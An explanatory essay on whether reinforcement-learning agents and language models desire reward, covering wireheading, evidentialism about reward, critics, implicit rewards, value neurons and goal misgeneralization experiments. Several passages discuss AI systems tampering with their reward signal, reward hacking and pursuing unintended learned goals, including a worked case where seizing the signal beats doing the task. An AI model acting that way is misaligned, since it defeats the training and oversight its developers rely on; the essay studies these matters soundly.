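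A desire for reward has an advantage when the tasks keep changing, since each new task would otherwise need a new habit. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a small mathematical model. A policy reasons about reward on a fraction p of its attempts, and it scores an average of a on those attempts and b on the others:

expected reward = p a + (1 − p) b

If a is greater than b, training raises p, but it also raises b as the policy's ordinary skill at the task improves. Suppose p is 0.01, a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, and the policy can learn each equally easily. In the model's equations, the first push on b is then about eighty times as strong as the push on p, because the policy so rarely produces the reasoning that training would strengthen. By the time the policy reasons this way often, doing so may no longer increase reward. Over many tasks the pushes on p can add up, provided that the habit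 of thinking about reward carries over from one task to another and ordinary skills mostly don't. The rarer the habit is initially, the more varied the training must be before it becomes dominant. These assumptions still need testing, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that selection arguments leave out a system's own reflection on its motives, which may matter a great deal in more capable systems.

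Selection therefore gives some reason to expect a language model to desire reward if it understands reward and trains on many imperfectly scored tasks. The corridor agent can't represent reward, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

Systems that plan are a different kind of exception. Turner's argument is about policies that learn which actions to take without predicting their consequences. A planner predicts and compares those consequences before it acts. In the corridor, it might predict a reward of 0.9 from the left door and 0.1 from the right, and go left because 0.9 is higher. Expected reward then helps to cause the turn, which it didn't do in the plain corridor agent. If M supplies the prediction, there is a desire for Whyte's principle to use, and M means that reward is on the left. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition maximises its expected reward, would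 pursue reward, but doubts that practical training leads to anything like it.

How much this exception covers depends on what the planner compares. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that planning in many systems uses a learned estimate of value, not the reward function itself. For this reason, Turner doesn't expect a game-playing program to optimize reward if it searches some moves ahead and then uses a network to evaluate the position. But the further such a program searches, the less the network's evaluation matters, and if it could search to the end of every game, it would be comparing actual results.

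Even a planner that uses the reward function directly might not want the reward signal. It could judge each predicted outcome by the function's own rule, for example that something with the weight of a coin should land on the scale. Such a planner would gain nothing by tampering with the number the scale sends, but a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted number would gain a great deal.

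### Reward as evidence

Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from exploiting a badly chosen reward function, where the measurement works as designed but measures the wrong thing.

Wireheading suggests an argument against the view that agents desire the reward signal itself. If the signal were all we wanted, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. But Paul de Font-Reaulx observes in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that we regard much milder behaviour of this sort, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological, and that we can resist it on reflection. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a person who resists might want the signal but want other things more.

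De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks the trouble comes from treating reward as both a simple signal that drives learning and the thing the agent ultimately pursues. Innate signals from food, sex and injury can drive learning, but if they were also what we ultimately pursued, love and science would only be means to them. Goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish are more plausible as things we ultimately pursue, but we have to learn them, and on this account of reward, learning already requires a goal.

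According to evidentialism, de Font-Reaulx's solution, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which is what the agent pursues. De Font-Reaulx compares this to perception. Light from an object produces a signal at the retina, which updates a representation of how far away the object is. That representation is about distance, even though it is based only on signals from the retina. Similarly, a reward signal updates a representation of value, but the representation is not about the signal. Other information can update it too, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

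In the formal model, a parameter θ, hidden from the agent, fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The agent receives observations, including reward signals, whose probabilities depend on θ. After each observation it revises its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, and it estimates the value of its options by averaging over the values of θ that remain possible. In an earlier online comment, de Font-Reaulx described standard reinforcement learning as the special case in which the reward signal is perfectly accurate and known to be so.

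Suppose a corridor agent could treat reward as evidence of value. It thinks it equally likely that a coin has a basic value of 1 and that it has none. It expects a reward signal after fetching a coin with probability 0.9 if coins have value and 0.1 if they don't. One signal raises its confidence that coins have value from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. Now suppose that after the first signal it jams the scoring program so that the signal always arrives. Both hypotheses predict the signals that follow, so the agent learns nothing from them and its confidence stays at 0.9. Jamming the program also gets it no more coins.

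Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already proposed a model with this structure in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A person issues an inner reward equal to the true utility of the current state. A function d, which represents any interference with the signal, then converts this inner reward into the reward the agent sees. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, d turns every inner reward into 1, so the reward the agent sees is no longer evidence of utility.

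De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational evidentialist agent doesn't wirehead, because it would be producing misleading evidence about its own target. We can discount a faked signal once we know its source, as we can an optical illusion, but an illusion usually looks the same even after we understand it. Similarly, the addicts who kept working for morphine that seemed worthless to them may have been responding to a signal that affected their behaviour whatever they thought of it. The conclusion therefore applies only to agents whose reasoning controls what they learn from the signal.

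It also depends on the agent's being nearly certain that the signal isn't valuable in itself. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure whether its reward comes from whatever controls the keyboard or camera, or from how satisfied its operators really are. Such an agent would benefit from trying to wirehead, to find out which is right. Even if the agent would learn nothing, a small doubt can be enough to make seizing the signal worthwhile. Suppose the corridor agent is 90% confident that coins are what matter and 10% confident that the signal is, and that it could produce a hundred signals in the time it takes to fetch a coin. Fetching the coin has an expected value of 1, because it brings one coin and one signal. Seizing the signal has an expected value of 0.1 × 100, or 10. Ordinary experience won't remove the doubt, since coins and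 signals have always come together.

### What would make basic value one thing rather than another

The evidentialist agent can fail even if it never tampers with anything. De Font-Reaulx shows that the agent's estimates approach the true values if its model of the evidence is sound and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. A simpler learner that feeds the signal into a standard learning rule also succeeds under certain assumptions, as long as the signal correctly measures the basic value of each step on average. Neither will succeed if, for instance, healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar instead.

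This example assumes that the agent's target is healthy eating. The target could instead be sugar, in which case the signal is excellent evidence of it. We can't call a signal misleading until we know what it is supposed to be evidence of. In the corridor, for example, a signal that follows both coins and washers is poor evidence of coins but good evidence of weight. We therefore can't identify basic value as whatever the agent would converge on if its evidence were good. Whyte had the same difficulty with normal conditions.

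De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says that whether anything in the world makes our representations of it accurate is a further question. If someone, Kurt, pursues holiness, we can explain everything he does without supposing that holiness exists. That may be enough for psychology, but success semantics depends on the answer to the further question. Say Kurt turns left because he believes the chapel is there. According to Whyte's principle, the truth condition of this belief is the condition that guarantees that turning left will make him holier. If nothing could make anyone holier, no condition guarantees this, and the principle gives no sensible truth condition to an ordinary belief about where a building is.

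We would normally appeal to Kurt's other desires, such as a desire to meet a friend at the chapel. But de Font-Reaulx holds that every motivational state aims to track expected basic value, so on this view the desire to meet a friend is ultimately a desire for holiness too. An evidentialist could count the more specific states as desires in their own right and use them to fix the content of beliefs, but then basic value would no longer fix that content.

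If something else settles what basic value is, a success theory can use it. M would then mean that going left leads to more of whatever θ makes valuable. This allows the reward to be wrong, which the arguments from reinforcement do not. For an animal, basic value could be whatever its reward signals evolved to track. For an AI system, a natural choice is what some person wants. M then means that a coin is on the left, and reward is the agent's evidence about that person's desire. De Font-Reaulx cites as a precedent for this choice a 2016 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are.

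## Learned values, critics and reward models as desires

A system receives reward only after it has acted, so it is hard to see how a desire for reward could combine with M to send the corridor agent left. What the agent has learned from earlier rewards is a better candidate in this respect, because the agent already has it when it chooses. If training has taught the agent to expect high reward from the green door, that expectation might be the desire.

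### Learning what to expect

Tan's CartPole program learned from the difference between the reward for a push and its critic's estimate of that reward. That is enough if every action earns its reward at once. When reward comes several steps later, the program must also judge steps that earned nothing. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing each estimate with the next one. Suppose an agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r. The error is:

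δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated reward from s onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The program then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the corridor takes three steps: from the entrance to the middle, from the middle to the green door, and through the door to the coin. Only the last step earns a reward, which is 1. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. On the first trip the only error comes at the coin, where δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for the door rises to 0.5. On the second trip the step from the middle to the door has an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, although it earns nothing, and the estimate for the middle rises to 0.25. On the third trip the first step has an error of 0.25, and the estimate for the entrance rises to 0.125.

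| After trip | Entrance | Middle | Green door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

With more trips, all three estimates approach 1 and the errors along the way disappear. The only error left comes at the start of a trip, when the prospect of a coin appears.

Something similar happens in animals. Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys got apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first their dopamine systems responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, their dopamine systems responded to the light instead of the juice. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the same kind of learning inside the language model Llama 3 70B as it learned from examples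 in its prompt.

### Marge and the frog legs

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we desire whatever our reward system treats as a reward when we get it. Pober thinks that we desire what the system predicts will be rewarding. In one of Pober's examples, Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she wanted frog legs all along, since they would have rewarded her whenever she ate them. Homer, by contrast, buys a chocolate bar that he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it. It turns out to be far too sweet, so on their theory he didn't want it.

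The original theory can explain these cases if, for example, Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober accepts that this is possible but finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire at the dinner party and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it.

Pober's argument from timing is stronger. Desires make us try to get things, so they must be active before we get those things. The brain's response to receiving a reward comes too late for this, but expected reward rises as soon as a cue appears. Pober concludes that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding, where the expectation belongs to the reward system and need not match what the person believes. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of such an expectation. The choice of theory matters for addiction. Addictive drugs make the reward system predict more reward than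 the drugs will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra motivation as an addition to the addict's desire and a reason to blame the addict less, while Pober's view treats it as part of the desire.

The timing argument shows that received reward isn't what motivates us to act, but not that every expectation of reward that comes before an action helps to cause it. A critic could predict a reward of 1 on every trip the corridor agent makes while M alone determines which way the agent goes. So for each learned quantity in an AI system, we have to ask whether the deployed agent contains it and whether it affects what the agent does.

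### Critics, reward models and planners

A critic usually fails on both counts. Engineers normally deploy the policy without it. Tan's program used its critic when choosing a push, but in most systems the critic only affects how the policy's weights change during training. If the corridor agent's desire were in a critic of this kind, the agent would lose the desire at deployment and still behave exactly as before.

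Many methods for training language models have no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the update rule compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the successes count as +0.5 and the failures as −0.5. The average takes the critic's place, but it is calculated rather than learned, and the training program doesn't use it again after the update. Two policies could in principle end up with identical weights, one trained with a critic and the other with group averages. If the desire were in the critic, only the first policy would ever have had it.

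Reward models are also usually outside the deployed agent. Some developers do use the reward model after training: the policy writes several answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In such a system the reward model guides behaviour. But Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers turned to human feedback for tasks where a reward function is hard to write, and that the method tries to model human preferences. Because the reward model learned to predict what people would choose, it is at least as natural to call its scores beliefs about other people's desires as to call them desires.

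The case for treating learned values as desires is strongest for systems that plan with them, such as MuZero, which learns to play board games and video games by searching through imagined moves. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes such a system as an agent with desires, plus a little demon that edits them. The desires are the agent's learned value function and its learned model of the reward for each step. The demon is the update rule, which compares how much the agent wanted something with how much reward followed and adjusts the wanting to fit.

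These learned values stay in the deployed agent because it can't plan without them, and they determine which plan it follows. A corridor agent built this way might have a value function that favors reaching the green door. If somebody moved the coin, the agent would still prefer plans that ended at the green door. If we count the value function as the agent's desire, M would mean that the green door is on the left.

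Byrnes also gives a reason to think that such a desire is often for something other than reward. Suppose a child learns that sweets predict certain reward signals, and much later learns that certain events in the brain predict them just as well. The child doesn't start to want the brain events, because the sweets already predict the reward, so the prediction error (δ in the formula above) is already 0 and can't make anything else attractive. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Like Turner's original argument, this one depends on the order in which the agent acquires its concepts, so it is weaker for language models, which learn about reward in pretraining.

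### A reward that every policy has

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The policy is sometimes said to contain its own reward model, which would put the reward inside the deployed agent. To see what this amounts to, start with a common training objective. The policy π should earn reward but stay close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training. For a prompt x, training tries to maximise the average, over the policy's answers y, of:

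r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. We can find the best policy by collecting everything under one logarithm:

−β log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator would be a set of probabilities if its values for all the possible answers added up to 1. Call their actual sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a policy π*:

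π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log (π/π*). That average is a standard measure of how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two are the same, so π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

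The method also assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Training adjusts π to maximize this probability for the choices people made. The policy's implicit reward is β log (π/π_ref).

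In the corridor, suppose β is 1 and the green door is on the left. The reference policy goes left 50% of the time, and the trained agent goes left 90% of the time. The implicit reward is log (0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for going left, and log (0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for going right. The difference is 2.2, and σ(2.2) is 0.9, so the formula predicts that people would choose left 90% of the time.

But this algebra doesn't require the policy to have learned from preferences. For any policy, and any reference that gives some probability to everything the policy might do, β log (π/π_ref) is a reward for which that policy is the best one, given the penalty. So even a network with random weights, or one ruined by a training error, has an implicit reward. The implicit reward also changes with the reference. Compared with a reference that goes left 99% of the time, the same corridor agent has an implicit reward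 of −0.10 for going left and 2.30 for going right, although it still goes left nine times in ten. Changing the reference can therefore reverse the supposed desire without changing the agent, so the desire isn't a state of the agent.

The implicit reward raises another problem for success semantics, because it depends on what the agent sees and does, not on what happens next. In the example, going left has an implicit reward of 0.59 whether there is a coin, a washer or nothing behind the door. If the agent desired this reward, M could never be false, so it would not be a belief.

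The implicit reward is also not a dependable guide to good reasoning. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) had language models write four candidates for each step of a maths solution and compared ways of choosing among them. Averaged across three models, choosing by an approximate implicit reward led to the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

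Values that researchers fit to a model's behaviour have a similar weakness. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across. They also tracked these weights through preference training. The weights are a useful summary of a model's choices, but they don't identify an internal state that causes those choices.

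### Value neurons

A policy may have formed an estimate of value inside its own network, even if it was trained without a critic. Xu and colleagues looked for such an estimate in language models. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and they call each position in the list a neuron. They used temporal-difference errors to train a small network, called a probe, to read the list and predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. Then they removed the neurons that the probe relied on least. The probe predicted almost as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons, and they named the remaining ones value neurons.

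To test whether the model itself depends on these neurons, they set the top 1% of them to zero in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning. They did this one layer at a time, for layers 2 to 5, and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. For comparison, they set the same number of other neurons to zero.

| Neurons silenced | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
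| None | 75.2% |
| Chosen at random | 74.6% |
| Best at predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| With the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by a standard pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

Silencing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced the model's accuracy to 1.2%. The damage seemed specific to reasoning. When the value neurons in layer 2 were silenced, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on a set of simpler maths problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. But silencing did the least harm to MATH500 scores in layer 2, so this comparison doesn't show whether factual recall would survive the much greater damage in layer 5.

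Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary causal evidence. A probe trained on different solutions might pick out different neurons. Some of the value neurons may also be positions with unusually large activations, and silencing those could disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to value. They partly checked for this by silencing four other kinds of position that earlier research had identified as unusual or important, which lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 percentage points in layer 2. They add that the term "value neuron" is an analogy with the brain and doesn't establish a biological correspondence.

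They also found that many of the value neurons were there before reinforcement learning. The top 1% in the original model overlapped with the top 1% in each of two reward-trained versions by about 0.28, where 1 means identical sets and 0.005 is expected by chance. The reward is therefore unlikely to be the only reason these neurons represent whatever they represent.

Even setting the caveats aside, the drop in accuracy isn't what we would expect from the loss of a desire. A chess player who stops caring about winning can still find the best move if someone pays her to. A low score on a maths test doesn't by itself show whether the model stopped trying, lost track of how well it was doing, or could no longer reason at all.

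### Predicting success and wanting it

The main objection to treating learned values as desires is that learned values are predictions. Someone can be certain of losing a bet and still want to win it, or expect to pass an exam without caring about it. Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false.

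Pober replies that beliefs and desires can have the same content and differ in what we should do with them. Suppose a woman believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and also wants it to be. If she wakes to grey skies, she should give up the belief but can keep the desire. If she had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would give her a reason to turn it on. So a state with the content of a prediction could still be a desire if the agent uses it as one.

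This seems right, but it doesn't show that learned values are desires, because agents use them like beliefs as well as like desires. Training corrects a value estimate whenever the outcome differs from it, as one should correct a belief. A planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which looks more like acting on a desire. But the planner might instead want reward and believe that the green door leads to it. With the coin moved, M is true if the value function is a desire for the green door, and false if it is a belief about reward.

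One way to tell a desire from a prediction is to change the state directly and observe the effects. If we made a mountaineer more confident of reaching the summit, she would check her map less and be slower to turn back, whereas if we made her want the summit more, she might set out despite a bad forecast. Choices alone won't always separate the two, because people also prefer options they expect to go well. The agent should therefore choose between outcomes it knows are certain, so that no prediction of success favours either. The state is working as a desire if strengthening the state that goes with one outcome still makes the agent choose that outcome more often, and telling the agent the facts again doesn't undo the effect; it is a prediction if strengthening it only makes the agent more confident.

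Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, ran something close to this test on the language model Qwen3-8B. They wrote conversations in which a player must work out a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from scores of +1 and −1. They compared the model's internal activity just before and just after the player's text satisfied the rule, and took the average difference as a direction, which they call the value axis. Pushing the model's activity along this axis while it solved maths problems made it more likely to say that its answer was correct and less likely to go back and correct itself. Pushing the other way had the opposite effects. We would expect the mountaineer's confidence to work in the same way.

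Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model by direct preference optimization, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The copies came to choose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. Yet the word scored highest on the value axis in only 36% of trials, up from 21%, so the axis can't be the main cause of the choice. In the original model, shifting the activity at an option's place in the user's list along the value axis didn't make the model pick that option more often. Shifting it along a different direction, based on the contrast between text written before and after the player's first success, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that this second direction represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval. It is a better candidate for a desire than the value axis, but a model that merely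 predicted approval, and wanted it for some other reason, would have made the same choices.

The same doubt affects a result from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They rewarded and punished language models for reaching different emoji in a maze, using emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. According to the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), pushing a model towards the pattern associated with punishment made it backtrack more, refuse more and report less confidence, even if it had never trained in the maze. Han and colleagues interpret the pattern as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. If they are right, the pattern can't also give the system its goals, since it estimates progress towards them.

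*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) provides some evidence that signals of this kind work more like information than like desires. In its experiments, adding a good or bad signal to a model's activity as it processed descriptions of visits to a zone changed the model's later choices. The effect was about as large when the visits were those of a person called Maya as when they were the model's own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. We treat a friend's good or bad experience of a restaurant in the same way, as information about the restaurant, whatever we want from it ourselves.

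A model can also have such information and not act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a small grid with hidden obstacles. A probe trained on a model's internal activity could usually identify which move would bring the model closer to the goal. In 34% to 58% of situations, the probe identified the best move and the model made a worse one, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. Shifting the activity along the direction the probe read had little effect on the model's choices. A shift based on how the activity naturally varies when one move becomes better than another affected them more reliably, and raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. The model's choices were therefore not driven by the information the probe read, which in any case concerned how to reach a goal that the prompt had supplied.

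Reinforcement learning may strengthen the connection between such information and action. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carries the agent to a good or a bad tile, sometimes after an announcement. They found a direction in the model's activity that separates good outcomes from bad. Pushing the activity along this direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while equally strong pushes in unrelated directions changed at most 1%. But removing the direction at three points in the network shrank the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements by only about 2%. So the direction could influence the model's actions, but normally had little effect on them. After one run of reinforcement learning in the maze, using a group-based method with no critic, removing the direction shrank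 the difference by 19%. The direction also predicted the remaining reward much better than before.

This is the nearest thing in the recent experiments to a learned value that stays in the policy and guides what it does. But it is only a small part of what guides the policy, since about four fifths of the difference remained without it. Its reading after the same outcome also depended on whether the model had received an announcement, so it isn't a simple measure of how good an outcome is. And it could instead be the model's belief about how things will turn out, with the desire for a good outcome somewhere else in the network, because removing such a belief would weaken the effect of the announcements just as much.

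## Goals the policy learned in place of the rewarded one

Training can also leave a policy with a goal that nobody rewarded. On one view, the agent desires whatever the trained policy pursues, and that goal fixes the content of its beliefs even where it differs from the reward. This view avoids the main objections to treating reward or a critic as the desire. The goal is in the policy, so the agent keeps it at deployment, and it helps produce each action, as Whyte's principle requires of a desire.

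### What training selects and what the policy pursues

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap is optimized by its designers to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimize for anything itself. A learning algorithm searches for a policy that does well by some standard, usually expected reward in reinforcement learning. The policy it finds may only react to its inputs, or it may run its own search, comparing possible plans by a standard represented inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer standard the base objective and the inner one the mesa-objective. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the policy does. Like Turner, they compare training with evolution.

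Inner standards are hard to find, so experimenters often use a weaker notion. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a policy's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the policy performs the corresponding task well there. The policy need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy has the abilities to achieve the intended goal in a new setting but competently pursues another goal that also fitted its training. An agent that gets stuck because its visual input is upside down doesn't meet this definition, since it isn't competently pursuing another goal.

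A policy's behavior in any one setting is consistent with many goals, so a learned goal has to be something the policy keeps bringing about as circumstances change. The corridor agent still reaches the green door after somebody moves the coin, which makes reaching it the best candidate for the agent's learned goal.

### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experiments on goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

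Anything that runs right will pick up some coins by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that just kept moving right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some effect on its behavior.

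A little variety in the coin's position during training made a large difference. When the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of training levels, Langosco and colleagues' agent was much more likely to pursue it in the test. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

The original agent could have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going. Its critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, which is another reason not to look for the policy's desire in its critic.

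Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar agent, which trains in mazes where every door is red and later heads for red things that aren't doors.

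A fourth agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the on-screen display of its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because the agent gets keys more often.

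Shah and colleagues found a similar result with shields. They trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on games of 100 steps stopped collecting shields once it had destroyed the monsters.

In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it could have detected the problem. Its behaviour is hard to explain if it wanted reward. Shah and colleagues came across this case rather than designing it, but they and others built many of the examples to go wrong, so we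 can't infer from the experiments how common such goals are.

Language models provide newer examples. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A and then pursued the position rather than the answer. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to cases where narrow training, such as on harmful advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely, though it is harder to name one outcome that such a model pursues. A model may even learn to pursue its grader's approval, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

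A language model can also be drawn to keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid that also contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

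### What such an agent believes

Suppose the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and reaches a crate, and an inner state J makes it jump to the right. On Whyte's principle, what J means depends on what the agent wants. If it wants the coin, J means roughly that jumping will bring it closer to the coin, which is false. If it wants to reach the end of the level, J means that jumping will bring it closer to the end, which is true. On the second reading, the agent has no false belief about the coin and may have no belief about it at all, since hiding the coin made little difference to such an agent's score.

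The permeable wall suggests a third reading, in which the agent wants to keep moving right. J then means that there is a way through to the right, and is about neither the coin nor the end of the level. This is a strange desire because nothing satisfies it permanently, but the principle still applies to one jump at a time.

The learned goal also changes which beliefs we should attribute to the agent during training, when everything went well. The designers of the maze with the yellow line might have described a state in their agent as a belief about where the line was. If the agent was after yellow things all along, that description was already wrong, and the gem only revealed the mistake. Likewise, if the corridor agent's learned goal is the green door, M has always meant that the green door is on the left. A further question is whether we should accept this or say instead that the agent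 wants the coin and makes a mistake.

### Habits without a goal

An agent that runs to the right may not want anything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick arguably has an objective that its behaviour optimizes, namely doing whatever it does. Success semantics can't use such a desire to fix the content of beliefs, because every action would fulfil it, and so no belief that combined with it to produce an action could be false. The implicit reward had the same problem.

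*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as learning a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this kind of distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path through a grid. In the first, the walker is heading for some unknown square. In the second, it follows a fixed rule that responds only to the kind of square in front of it. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 for the first explanation when paths led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when paths wandered randomly until they reached a familiar route. But the experimenters generated these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained networks. The result also depends on which rules are considered, since a rule that used the walker's position could produce the same direct paths.

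Looking inside the network gives a better reply. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, without a built-in planner. The agent still learned to form plans that represented the long-term effects of its moves, and altering those plans changed what it did, so reward training can produce more than habits.

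The corridor agent has nothing inside it but M and a connection from M to going left, so if a goal requires an inner search, the agent has no goal and M has no content. The agent does have a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, but so does a thermostat. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes a position in between, counting implicit representations as goals if they play a role similar to that of explicit ones. One sign of such a role would be finding another route when the usual one is blocked. The Sokoban agent might do this, but the corridor agent has no other route.

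### Cheese when it is close

A policy's goal may also vary from one situation to the next. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained with the cheese near the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. They could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when they controlled for the number of steps, as if seeing the cheese nearby made the agent go for it. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

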